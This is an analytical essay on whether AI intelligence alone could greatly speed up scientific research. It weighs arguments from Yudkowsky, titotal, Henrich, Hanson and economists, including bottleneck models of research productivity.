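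The minimum applies to the information needed, though, and one experiment can yield much more than one bit. If a test printed the faulty part's number, one test would be enough. DNA sequencers and particle detectors record billions of bits in a single run. Inventing an instrument that records more can therefore save more experiments than better planning with a poor instrument, if the extra bits bear on the question.

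### Three frames of a falling apple

*That Alien Message* is about how much a reasoner can extract from a fixed amount of data. In the story, flickering stars carry a signal of one bit per second, and one person in a thousand is as able as Einstein. The flickering stops after a month and a half, when people have about four million bits. They work out that the bits form a picture, and after years of analysis the two leading theories are that it shows objects in a five-dimensional space or that it is a stage in a kind of computer program. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He says there is certainly a limit to what anyone can deduce, but people wrongly assume that it must be close to what they can do themselves.

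In the story, a whole civilisation of geniuses produces the right candidate theory after a decade of work, but needs a tiny amount of new data to identify it. When a second picture begins to arrive ten years after the first, its first 128 bits, about two minutes of signal, are enough to discredit the leading versions of the computer-program theory. A third picture forces a major change to the surviving version. The characters also have a good way to get more from old data. They show new students only the first 32 rows of a picture, ask them for a theory, and check whether it predicts the other 224. The old data then serve as a fresh test. An AI could do the same with much of the published record, if it had not already learned the answers in training.

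titotal disputes the story's best-known claim, that three webcam frames of a falling apple would be enough to suggest general relativity. In titotal's view, the first few frames would teach a great deal, such as that objects exist in three dimensions and that they accelerate as they fall. After that the returns diminish quickly, since frame 21 looks much as the first 20 would lead anyone to expect.

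The frames would even seem to count against Newton's theory that all masses attract each other, because two apples falling side by side do not visibly approach one another. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, their attraction moves each by only about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller, which doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with billions of times more force. To explain the fall by Newton's theory, the AI would have to suppose that a body about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than an apple lies out of view. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground pulls on things, or that the camera is aboard an accelerating spaceship.

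Measuring the gravitational attraction between ordinary objects takes specialized equipment. titotal cites Henry Cavendish, who did it in the eighteenth century with a 160-kilogram ball and a delicate balance in a draught-proof enclosure. Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's takes even finer measurements, such as those of Mercury's orbit and the eclipse. titotal adds that the sample pictures in the essay were made with graphics software that contains neither theory.

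titotal and Yudkowsky are partly discussing different claims. titotal takes the passage to mean that the AI would give Newton's gravity a high probability and Einstein's a decent one, which is more than Yudkowsky wrote. On the weaker reading, the AI only has to think of relativity, and defenders of the passage note that the theory's equations would fit in less than a kilobyte. But the AI must also explain the camera, the planet and the apples, and that description is much longer than any law of physics. The spaceship resembles Einstein's starting point, the idea that someone in a closed lift cannot tell gravity from acceleration. The frames therefore contain one of his clues, but nothing that would make the AI prefer his theory to much simpler ones.

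titotal accepts that an AI with the same experimental results as human physicists could have found the laws far faster than they did. This leaves a large role for intelligence, and researchers have started to test how much of it current AI can fill.

### Can AI find laws from little data?

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested training a language model only on knowledge from before 1911 to see whether it could discover general relativity. Zhang (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an Einstein-style scientific breakthrough?"), describes several such attempts. In one, Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900 and prompted it with puzzling observations and with Einstein's lift thought experiment. One of its answers was that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the quantum theory of light,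 but it failed in most cases and seemed to be imitating the phrasing of old texts.

The model's failure is weak evidence about what better reasoners could do. According to AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?*, it had 3.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by current standards. A larger model would need more old text than may exist. A success would also be hard to interpret, because the model might have seen later text. Another team's model, meant to know nothing after 1930, sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly, probably because its sources were misdated.

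In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind argues that the difficulty isn't only a matter of size. He points out that Einstein had very little data that conflicted with Newton, so he couldn't have found relativity by generalising from many examples. He had to propose new premises and then deduce their consequences. Zahavy thinks current language models can do the deduction but can't make the initial leap to new premises. Einstein's example supports Yudkowsky's point that a mind can reach a deep theory from sparse data. It doesn't show that such leaps are reliable, since experiments have ruled out most of the many bold premises physicists have proposed.

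AI has quickly become better at planning experiments. The British research agency ARIA built a program called Albert that places language models in small virtual worlds whose laws differ from ours. A model has three to six simulated instruments and up to 24 hours to work out roughly five hidden rules by experiment. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) reports that scores rose steeply across models released in the preceding six months. GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world, and Gemini 3.5 Flash found every relationship in a world built around cause and effect. But neither found more than three of the five rules in the physics, ecology or genetics world, and there were some rules that no model found.

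These scores are generous because ARIA counted the best of three runs and did not penalise false rules. They are also dated, as OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models. A more lasting problem is that the virtual worlds are simpler than real research, with instruments that always work and only a few rules in each world. A reasoner could therefore save far more experiments there than in a laboratory, where the sample may be dirty.

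### Molecular manufacturing

People disagree most about how many experiments a superintelligence would need to develop molecular manufacturing. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed this technology in the 1980s and detailed it in a 1991 thesis. Chemists usually mix ingredients and let the molecules collide at random. Drexler instead imagined tiny machines that would build objects piece by piece, holding reactive molecules and pressing them together in exactly the right place. A factory of such machines could build a second factory, those two could build two more, and repeated doubling would make production cheap on a vast scale.

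Yudkowsky has long argued that a superintelligence could develop molecular nanotechnology mostly by calculation. He expected it to start with proteins, which laboratories can already make to order, and use them to build more capable machines. If he is right, one of the most powerful technologies anyone has proposed requires few experiments, and the strong version of the thesis is true in the case that matters most.

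titotal's *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023) reviews what happened when people tried. In the early 2000s Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration, which planned to build structures out of diamond, chosen for its strength and stiffness. They hoped to be assembling complex structures in large quantities by 2023 and selling factories by 2030. Nearly all the work was theoretical.

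One of their papers simulated the most basic step, placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface and leaving it there. At this scale a tool cannot grip and let go, so it has to bond to the carbon pair, bond the pair to the surface, and then pull away. This works only if the right bonds break. titotal compares it to laying bricks with one hand glued to the brick. The calculations showed that the pair would need less energy to come away with the tool than to stay on the surface. In simulations of the whole movement, a tool tipped with germanium failed four times out of five, and one tipped with silicon failed every time. The tools would also stick to each other if they met. A later paper, with more advanced simulations, found that the germanium tool worked every time. titotal doubts this result, and only an experiment could settle which simulation is right.

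That experiment never took place. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had criticised Drexler's ideas, agreed to try, and his team began in 2008. The team had to see the diamond surface before it could place atoms on it, but after ten months it had only a few blurred images. The microscope's tip has to be sharp to the last atom, and when it lost its shape the team had to move it to a piece of metal, restore it and bring it back. Years of calculation about the best tool for diamond did not help with this problem. On silicon, researchers can usually repair the tip on the spot, and they can prepare a clean surface just by heating it. The team switched to silicon and flipped a tiny switch on it by mechanical force.

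The case fits Kelly's view well, but better reasoning might have saved some of the effort. Moriarty had warned in a 2004 debate that even the simplest step was nearly impossible in practice, and that molecules often stick to the tip for good. A reasoner who gave enough weight to experimenters' experience might have started with silicon. titotal thinks faster software would have let the theorists study silicon as well as diamond, and might have led them to something the experimenters could use.

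Someone who runs a company trying to build this technology gave a similar report in an online discussion of titotal's work. They said the simulations are nowhere near precise enough to find movements that reliably place atoms, and their errors are often larger than the energy differences that determine which reaction occurs. AI could help design bigger, stiffer parts, for which simpler calculations are enough, but the first steps would take years of laboratory work whether a person or a machine did the thinking. They also said that no method much faster than the current ones could cover all the relevant cases, but they gave no proof, and the history of GW is a reason to doubt that claim.

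*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* adds that an experienced engineer can design a complicated circuit board that works the first time because other people have already tested every chip and documented exactly how it behaves. Nanoscale machinery has no such catalogue of parts, so someone has to do experiments to create one.

Yudkowsky replied that the same style of argument would have led people in 2008 to say that even a superintelligence could not predict how proteins fold, and that some people did tell him so. At the time, he had claimed only that a superintelligence could choose special proteins that fold predictably. AlphaFold, which is not a superintelligence, later predicted how proteins fold.

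The AlphaFold precedent is a good reason not to call a calculation impossible. It is weaker evidence that AI could do without experiments, because AlphaFold learned from an archive of experimental results, and no similar archive exists for placing atoms by machine. This objection doesn't refute Yudkowsky's point that a designer can choose predictable cases, since the designer needs only one route that works.

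Drexler makes a related point in *Radical Abundance*, which a commenter quotes in the same discussion. People built bridges long before anyone could calculate the stresses in them, and engineers still look up the strength of steel in a table instead of deriving it from physics. How much an engineer needs to know depends on the design. If the strength of a bond is uncertain by 5 percent, for example, a machine can pull 10 percent harder than the calculation requires. But a safety margin doesn't solve the problem with the carbon pair, because pulling harder doesn't determine which bond breaks. The designer would have to find different chemistry. The values in the steel table also came from experiments, in which people pulled samples until they broke.

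In the comments on the review, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the slow progress of human researchers was irrelevant. He asked whether a million superintelligences could build some such factory within a few years, and put the chance at about 50 percent, or 5 percent for one made of diamond-like material. He expected them to have plenty of insight, but was unsure whether they would run short of data or computing power first. titotal estimated that the technology would take at least 60 years at the current rate of research, if it came at all, and thought that even the superintelligences would need more than a few years. Both admitted that their numbers were guesses. Forecasts in this field have a poor record. In 1999, for example, Yudkowsky expected the technology by 2010.

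Titotal and Kokotajlo did agree that self-replicating machines more impressive than bacteria are very probably possible with some material. Titotal argued that experiments would be the bottleneck, because an AI that relied on people in laboratories would have to work at their speed, and people would need more than a few years to build it an automated laboratory. Kokotajlo replied that with a million superintelligences directing a willing country, a specialised laboratory might take less than a year, or a couple of years at most. By this stage, neither was claiming that thought could replace a laboratory, and they were arguing about how fast people could build one.

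## Did greater intelligence drive humanity's own technological rise?

titotal and Kokotajlo had to guess what superintelligences could do with a laboratory, because nobody has seen one at work. But minds have improved a great deal at least once before, when the ancestors of people became cleverer than other apes. People have since landed on the Moon, while chimpanzees still crack nuts with stones. Optimists about AI think this shows how much technology a modest improvement in minds can bring. Their critics give most of the credit to knowledge that people have passed on and added to for thousands of generations.

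### The growth of the brain

Yudkowsky (2013) argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that small changes to the brain made humans much more capable than chimpanzees. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's (other estimates are nearer three) and has the same main parts. If better thinking always required exponentially more hardware, so small an increase could not have had so large an effect. Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference to better wiring.

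He then argues that the benefits of extra thinking continued to justify the energy it used. Over time, natural selection should divide the body's energy so that a little more would add about as much to an animal's chances of leaving offspring whether it went to the brain or to the immune system. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let it do the same thinking on 19 percent. If more thinking were worth little, brains would then shrink, just as a household with enough light spends less on electricity after buying efficient bulbs. But our ancestors' brains grew, so more thinking must have been worth the extra energy.

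The mathematics of evolution supports the same conclusion. A mutation that raises the number of offspring by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading to everyone, and the spread takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of N. With an advantage of 3 percent and a population of 500,000, the chance is 6 percent and the spread takes 875 generations, or about 22,000 years. At 0.3 percent, the chance falls to 0.6 percent and the spread takes more than 200,000 years. If the advantage from each improvement in the brain had fallen to 0.3 percent, the brain would hardly have evolved any further.

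All this concerns how many children people had, though, not what they invented. If people preferred witty mates, a little more wit could bring many more children without making anyone a much better engineer. Yudkowsky accepts that this may have inflated the reproductive rewards of intelligence. Brains also stopped growing long before technology took off. People 20,000 years ago had brains at least as large as ours, and Neanderthals' may have been larger. Difficult births might explain why heads grew no bigger, but it is also possible that more intelligence no longer brought a net benefit.

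### Learning from other people

According to Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023), Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution at Harvard, thinks the human brain grew because genes and culture have shaped each other for more than a million years. Once our ancestors had useful skills to copy, the best learners had an advantage, which favoured adaptable brains and a long childhood in which to learn. CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, describes a snowball effect in which better learners accumulated more knowledge, which made learning still more valuable. On this account, a bigger brain was useful mainly because it could hold more of what other people had discovered.

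Clever people can be helpless without local knowledge. In 1854 a US Navy party led by Isaac Strain got lost in the Darién jungle, in what is now Panama. The men were motivated and cooperated well, but they could not feed themselves in a forest where local people had long lived, and several starved.

Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna call a society's network of learners its "collective brain". They argue that inventions come mostly from luck, combining existing ideas and small improvements, so the pace of invention depends on how many people are in contact, how accurately they pass on skills and how much they differ. Individual brains have changed little in 20,000 years, while tools and shared knowledge have grown enormously, so better brains cannot explain the growth.

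This argument is convincing about the past 20,000 years, but it is weaker evidence about AI than it seems. Intelligence stayed roughly constant throughout recorded history while technology advanced, so history contains no direct test of what greater intelligence would have added.

Henrich put part of the theory into a simple model in 2004. In each generation, N people try to copy the most skilled person. A typical copy falls short by an amount α, but results vary with a spread of β, and now and then somebody surpasses the original. The average skill then changes in each generation by

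−α + β(ln N + 0.577).

Skill grows only if the population is larger than e^(α/β − 0.577). If α is eight times β, the threshold is about 1,700 people, and a smaller group gradually loses skill. If better teaching halves α, the threshold falls to about 30.

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Its few thousand people later stopped making bone tools and eating fish. Critics reply that the Tasmanians may have had good reasons to stop, such as getting more food for their effort by hunting seals and other game.

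### Apes, islands and paper planes

In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 105 two-year-old children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks included tracking hidden food, judging quantities and using a stick as a tool. The social tasks involved copying a solution, following a gaze and understanding gestures. The table gives the share of correct answers.

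| | Physical tasks | Social tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

If humans were simply more intelligent in general, the children should have outperformed the apes on both physical and social tasks. They led only on the social tasks, which fits Henrich's account. But a human experimenter gave all the tests, which probably helped the children on the social ones. Most of the apes were also several years older than the children, whose brains were still far from fully grown. The tests show which abilities appear first in people, and adults would presumably have outperformed the apes on physical tasks too.

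Other animals also learn from one another. In a study published in 2024, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees a puzzle box that none of them solved in three months. After the researchers trained one animal in each group, 14 others learned to solve it by watching. Chimpanzees can therefore acquire a skill that they had failed to invent, but they seem to lack the habit of adding one such skill to another over generations.

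Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) compared population size with the number of kinds of fishing and shellfish-gathering tools in ten Pacific island societies around the time of early European contact. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Between those two, each doubling of population went with roughly a quarter more kinds of tool. But the pattern is loose. The Trobriand Islands, with 8,000 people, had 19 kinds, fewer than the 22 on Tikopia, which had 1,500 people. Mark Collard and colleagues found that the riskiness of the environment predicted the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools, while population size did not. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues, including Collard, concluded that neither the models nor the archaeological record supports a general link between population size and tool complexity.

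Laboratory experiments have also given conflicting results. In 2014 Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues asked students to recreate a complicated picture with unfamiliar software and then write advice for the next "generation". Some students learned from one predecessor and others from five. After ten generations, the worst student with five predecessors did better than the best student with one. But in a larger experiment in 2019, Nicolas Fay and colleagues had 543 people make paper planes after looking at planes by one, two or four predecessors. The planes flew further over the generations only when each person had a single predecessor. People with more predecessors saw better planes but seemed to have trouble remembering and picking out the best ones. Fay and colleagues suggested that having more predecessors may help only in certain conditions, for example when people get detailed information,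 as the students did.

Another experiment tested whether technology can improve without anyone understanding it. In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues asked chains of five people to make a wheel roll down a track faster by moving weights along its spokes. Each person was given the previous person's last two settings. The wheels became faster along the chain, but the last people understood the physics no better than the first. With only four weights to move, though, people could try much of the range of possible settings by trial and error. A jet engine has far too many parts for anyone to improve it much by adjusting them without a theory.

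Large groups don't always make good use of their members. In 1999 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game against more than 50,000 people, who discussed each move online and then voted. Kasparov won. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that a single well-connected brain can beat a huge number of brains that have to communicate in words. He later learned that Kasparov had been reading his opponents' discussion, which he says substantially weakens the evidence. The game was also close, and almost none of the voters would have lasted long on their own against Kasparov, so the crowd gained a lot from working together.

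### Hanson against Yudkowsky

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects blog posts, mostly from 2008, in which the two men drew opposite lessons from this history. Hanson measures progress by the growth of population and resource use. He finds three great accelerations, which came with the first humans, farming and industry, and judges them to be similar in size. Only the first involved a new kind of brain. Hanson thinks farming began when people had accumulated enough small discoveries about plants and animals to live in one place. He guesses that industry began when the economy had become large and dense enough to support networks of specialists.

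Hanson's favourite example is Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build better tools for building tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext, years ahead of everyone else. Yet the team never became radically more productive, even at making tools, and in the early 1970s it lost most of its funding. Hanson concludes that a few key insights are rarely enough to make an effective tool, and that it also takes thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

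Yudkowsky replies that a computer mouse improves only a small part of the work. If a tool makes one activity 50 percent better, and that activity accounts for 5 percent of a team's performance, the team improves by 2.5 percent. The rest of the team's performance depends on what happens inside people's heads, which Engelbart could not change. Yudkowsky suggests that the outcome might have been different if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. He thinks history leads people to underestimate what AI could do, because humans have never been able to use their inventions to build themselves better brains.

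Yudkowsky also objects to measuring progress by population. If a new kind of wolf hunts 20 percent better but needs 10 percent more food, the same forest may support fewer wolves. The objection is fair, but it also makes his own theory harder to test. Hanson complains that a theory that cannot be connected to the historical record gives little reason for confidence. Yudkowsky answers that he makes only rough predictions, which need less evidence.

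Hanson thinks people differ from chimpanzees in their ability to save knowledge that used to disappear when its owner died. If so, the gain may not be repeatable, since a species can begin to accumulate knowledge only once. *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding, 2020) similarly treats abstract understanding as a step from nothing to something that people have already taken. On this view, the difference between a smarter machine and people would not be like the difference between people and chimpanzees.

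Yudkowsky takes this objection seriously and suggests that going from sharing none of what each individual knows to sharing 1 percent might matter more than going from 1 percent to 99 percent. But he notes that printing seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing had, which would be odd if the most important step had already happened. He also thinks it unlikely that so young a species has already passed every important threshold. Comparing people with chimpanzees can't settle the question, because intelligence and the ability to accumulate knowledge rose together.

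### Do cleverer people invent more?

Comparing living people gives a cleaner test, because people in the same country share much the same technology and knowledge. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth followed more than 2,000 Americans who had scored in the top 1 percent on reasoning tests by age 13. Even within this group, the odds of later holding a patent were about three times as high for the top quarter of scorers as for the bottom quarter.

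Rich parents might explain some of this, since they can pay for better schools. Philippe Aghion and colleagues tested this by linking Finnish patents to the test scores of men entering military service. Men with higher scores were more likely to become inventors, even when compared with brothers close in age who grew up in the same home.

Much besides ability still affects who becomes an inventor. In 2019 Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues studied 1.2 million American inventors and found that children from the richest 1 percent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-average incomes. In New York school records, differences in mathematics scores at about age eight explained less than a third of the gap between richer and poorer children. Children who grew up near inventors were more likely to invent, and tended to invent in the same field.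 This suggests that they learned something from the people around them, as Henrich would expect.

These studies also measure how ability affects a person's own record, and society may gain less. If two engineers are racing to invent the same device, the cleverer one gets the patent, but everyone else gets the device only slightly sooner. Such races are common. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and the telephone. But a patent count also misses what other people later build on an idea, so the benefit to society could be larger or smaller than these figures suggest.

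### Why CRISPR took so long

Amodei gives CRISPR as an example of a discovery that better minds could have made sooner. It is a bacterial immune system that biologists took 25 years to turn into a tool for editing genes. At least part of the delay came from a lack of data. In 1987 a Japanese team noticed odd repeated sequences in the DNA of a gut bacterium, but had no idea what they were for. Bacteria copy the short stretches of DNA between the repeats from viruses that attack them, but biologists could not learn this until they found the same stretches in a virus. When the Spanish microbiologist Francisco Mojica searched the databases in the early 2000s, he had about 4,500 stretches to compare, and only 88 of them matched any known sequence. Biologists did not read the complete genome of a bacterium until 1995. A brilliant reasoner in 1990 could have guessed that the repeats were part of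 an immune system, but would have had almost no data to support the guess.

Better thinking could have saved more time later. Several journals rejected Mojica's finding before it appeared in 2005. For years, biologists had wanted a simple way to cut DNA at a chosen place, and by then they were designing a new protein for each cut, which was slow. In 2008 two researchers suggested that CRISPR might do the job. But the simplest version of the system needs a small RNA molecule that a team discovered only in 2011, by sequencing RNA in the laboratory. A year later researchers showed that they could direct the system to cut DNA wherever they chose.

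About 18 of the 25 years passed before anyone published evidence of what CRISPR was, largely because researchers lacked data. Quicker thinking might have saved several of the other seven years. This supports Amodei's claim that the discovery could have come years earlier, but it doesn't support the idea that thinking alone could have brought it forward by decades. An AI that could order the sequencing of many more viruses might have saved much more time.

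Amodei adds that most of biology's major discoveries do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once. If he is right, having many AI researchers would help even if each discovery still needed several years of experiments.

### What many copies could share

The cultural account may predict large gains from AI, though people often use it to argue against fast progress. A scientist spends over 20 years in education, can pass on only part of what they know, and eventually dies. When one AI system learns something, its developers can in principle give the result to every copy. Yudkowsky imagines thousands of Einsteins who can read each other's thoughts.

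In Henrich's model, perfect copying reduces α to zero, so even a small group never loses a skill. Adding more copies of one system then helps little. The gain depends on the logarithm of N, so a million copies would improve less than twice as fast as a thousand. The advantage might be even smaller, because the model also assumes that learners differ. Copies of one system tend to try the same things and make the same mistakes, which reduces β.

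Experiments with people suggest that sharing everything at once can hinder discovery. In 2016 Derex and Boyd had groups of six search for a remedy in a computer game, where the best results came from combining two separate lines of discovery. Groups in which everyone could see everyone else's work tended to settle on a single line. Groups with only partial contact kept pursuing both and more often combined them. Developers could imitate this by training varied AI systems and limiting what those systems share. AI might also avoid the problem in the paper-plane experiment, since a computer can easily keep track of far more than four planes.

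AI does not repeat the jump from chimpanzee to human just by learning to accumulate knowledge, because it starts from what people have already written down. Hanson's test is to ask what knowledge people still lose that a new system could save. Good candidates include the results of failed experiments that nobody publishes and the know-how of retiring engineers, much of which is hard to write down. Saving this knowledge would help, though it is hard to say how much.

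The cultural account also depends on people trying things and seeing what works. Copies of an AI can test a program or a proof thousands of times an hour and share every result, so in software and mathematics they could build up knowledge far faster than any human society has. But to learn what a new drug does in the body, they would all have to wait for the same clinical trial.

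## How much faster does research go if only the thinking improves?

A clinical trial that takes up most of a project holds it back much more than one that takes up a small part. Economists have built models on this observation to estimate how much faster research would go if AI did the thinking. Their estimates range from a gain of less than 50% to growth with no limit. The estimates differ mostly because economists disagree about how many research tasks AI can take over and whether extra work on one task can make up for too little on another.

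### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a program cannot save more time than that part took. The same limit applies to research. Suppose a project takes 12 months, four for thinking and eight for experiments. If AI makes the thinking instant, the project still takes eight months, so it goes 1.5 times as fast. In general, if thinking takes a share s of the time, making it instant makes the project go 1/(1 − s) times as fast.

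Amdahl's law assumes that the experiments don't change. But a laboratory that saved money on thinking could spend it on more equipment and technicians, and better thinking could let it get by with fewer experiments.

### A speed limit for research

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, allows for both adjustments. In his model, research consists of many tasks, such as choosing a question, writing code and imaging cells. People can do all of them and machines can do some. The rate of progress is proportional to a generalised mean of the tasks' outputs:

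(average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

Here r is the output of one task, and θ measures how strong the bottlenecks are. If θ is 1, this is the ordinary average, and plenty of one task can make up for a shortage of another. If θ is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the smallest values. As θ falls towards minus infinity, only the slowest task counts. If two equally important tasks both start with an output of 1 and the output of one grows without limit, the ordinary average also grows without limit, but the harmonic mean never exceeds 2.

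The laboratory has a fixed budget, D, and pays fixed prices. If c is the cost of one unit of a task's output, the fastest progress the laboratory can buy is proportional to

D / J^(1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

and J is the average of c^b over all the tasks. When the laboratory divides its money in the best way, each group of tasks takes the same share of the budget as it contributes to J.

Now suppose that some tasks, which together take a share s of the budget, become infinitely productive. The cost of their output falls to zero, so they drop out of J, which shrinks to (1 − s) times its old size. Progress speeds up by a factor of

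(1 − s)^(−1/b).

This is the limit on research speed, because improving those tasks further would add nothing. When θ is −1, b is 1/2 and the limit is 1/(1 − s)². One factor of 1/(1 − s) comes from Amdahl's law, and the other appears because the laboratory puts the money it has saved into the remaining tasks.

Wages make up about two thirds of research spending in rich countries, so Benjamin Jones assumes that machines and other non-human inputs make up the other third. The table gives the limits when θ is −1. Its middle column shows the share of original spending that went to tasks AI does not change.

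| Tasks that become infinitely productive | Spending on the other tasks | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the machine tasks | 83% | 1.44 times |
| All machine tasks | 67% | 2.25 times |
| All machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 50% | 4 times |
| Half of the machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 23% | 18 times |
| Half of the machine tasks and all human tasks | 17% | 36 times |
| All machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 7% | 225 times |

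The rows with limits of 18 and 36 apply the formula to cases that Benjamin Jones does not calculate. These cases matter because "machine tasks" include the work of microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings, which better thinking would not make infinitely productive. Jones assumes that it would when he calculates his limit of 225. If half of the machine tasks stay as they are, the limit falls by more than 90 percent, and even an AI that took over every human task could speed up research at most 36 times.

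Amodei's question about the marginal returns to intelligence can also be answered with the model. At first, making machines 1 percent better at the tasks they already do speeds up progress by about a third of 1 percent, because machines take a third of the budget. The return falls as machines improve and take a smaller share of the budget. Machines 100 times as good as today's would make progress 2.04 times as fast, which is close to the maximum of 2.25 times.

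Taking over more tasks helps much more. To speed up progress tenfold, as Amodei predicts for biology, AI would have to take over at least about half of the tasks that people now do, however good it was at them. If it took over 60 percent, machines would have to be about 100 times as productive as now, and if it took over 80 percent, only about ten times. If half of the machine tasks could not improve, a tenfold gain would be possible only if AI took over at least 78 percent of human tasks.

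### How firm is the limit?

The estimate of θ comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones of how research teams' results varied with their members, across hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They found that θ was below zero in every field and about −1 in the typical one. But this measures how researchers combine with other researchers, and an AI might combine quite differently with a centrifuge or a technician.

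Benjamin Jones supports the estimate informally by asking whether progress exploded when machines became vastly better at some important task. A computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists do not understand the economy millions of times better. This is good evidence that θ is below zero, since otherwise doing one task infinitely well would be enough for unlimited progress. It doesn't help much in judging whether θ is nearer −0.5 or −2. In the case with a limit of 18, the limit would be about 79 if θ were −0.5 and about 9 if it were −2.

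The model may be too optimistic for some kinds of research because it assumes that a laboratory can use the money it saves to speed up whatever tasks are left. Some tasks, such as waiting for mice to age, don't go faster with more spending. If the savings couldn't speed up any of the remaining tasks, only Amdahl's law would apply, and the limit of 18 would fall to about 4.

Other assumptions may make the model too pessimistic. It holds the budget fixed, but if each dollar spent on research brought four times as much progress, companies and governments would probably spend more. In the model, doubling the budget doubles the speed. It also holds prices fixed, which is reasonable while research is only about 3 percent of the economy. But if every laboratory tried to expand at once, equipment and skilled technicians would become more expensive, and some of the extra money would go to higher prices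 instead of more research.

The speedup also depends on the field. In mathematics or software design, nearly all tasks are cognitive, so a superhuman AI could speed up progress enormously. In drug development and particle physics, experiments are a large share of the work, so Benjamin Jones expects modest gains.

Modest gains can still change the world over a long period. If productivity growth rose by 44 percent, the lowest limit in the table, it would go from about 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year. After 150 years, people would be about 50 times as rich as today.

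### Weak links in the economy

New technology raises living standards only if the rest of the economy can use it, and economists have found bottlenecks there too. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Charles Jones and Tonetti, 2026) describes production as a chain of tasks whose weak links limit total output. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another, and θ = (σ − 1)/σ. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. The paper uses a σ of 0.3, or a θ of about −2.3, so the bottlenecks are stronger than in Benjamin Jones's examples.

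If tasks that account for a share s of the economy become infinitely productive, and nothing else changes, total output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software is about 2 percent of the US economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1 percent. If AI did all cognitive work infinitely well, and that work accounted for a third of the economy, output would rise by less than 20 percent. These figures leave out any gain from moving programmers and office workers into other jobs, so they are probably too low for the long run.

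Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, uses computers to illustrate a weak-link economy. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate. The share of US business income going to the owners of computers and related equipment has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to about 3 percent, even though computing power has grown enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses should have spent a growing share of their money on it as it became cheaper.

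Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs, and that most growth has come from shifting more tasks to machines. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the United States would have lost 87 percent of its later productivity growth. The weakest part of this estimate is the history of automation, which they obtained by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when. If the true rate of automation was half as high, the gap in annual improvement between machines and people across the business sector might be as small as 0.1 percentage points.

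They then simulate the future in two ways. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth speeds up so slowly that incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent higher than they would have been with constant growth. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent a year by 2030 and nearly reaches 10 percent by 2040. In the model, incomes then become infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so this result means only that the model breaks down. Even in this extreme case, the explosion takes about 40 years from the simulation's start in 2020, because human work limits production until machines can do the last few tasks.

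The numbers are preliminary. The draft of January 2026 put the first gain at 19 percent rather than 13.

Benjamin Jones calls the combination of slow tasks within research and slow sectors in the economy a "double bottleneck". Health has the same structure, since a person cured of cancer can still die of heart disease. A tenfold speedup in a few fields would therefore speed up gains in living standards or lifespans by much less than tenfold.

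### Ideas that get harder to find

The limits in the table all apply to the speed of research just after AI improves. Research may slow down later, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, 2020) measured this for computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but maintaining that pace took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

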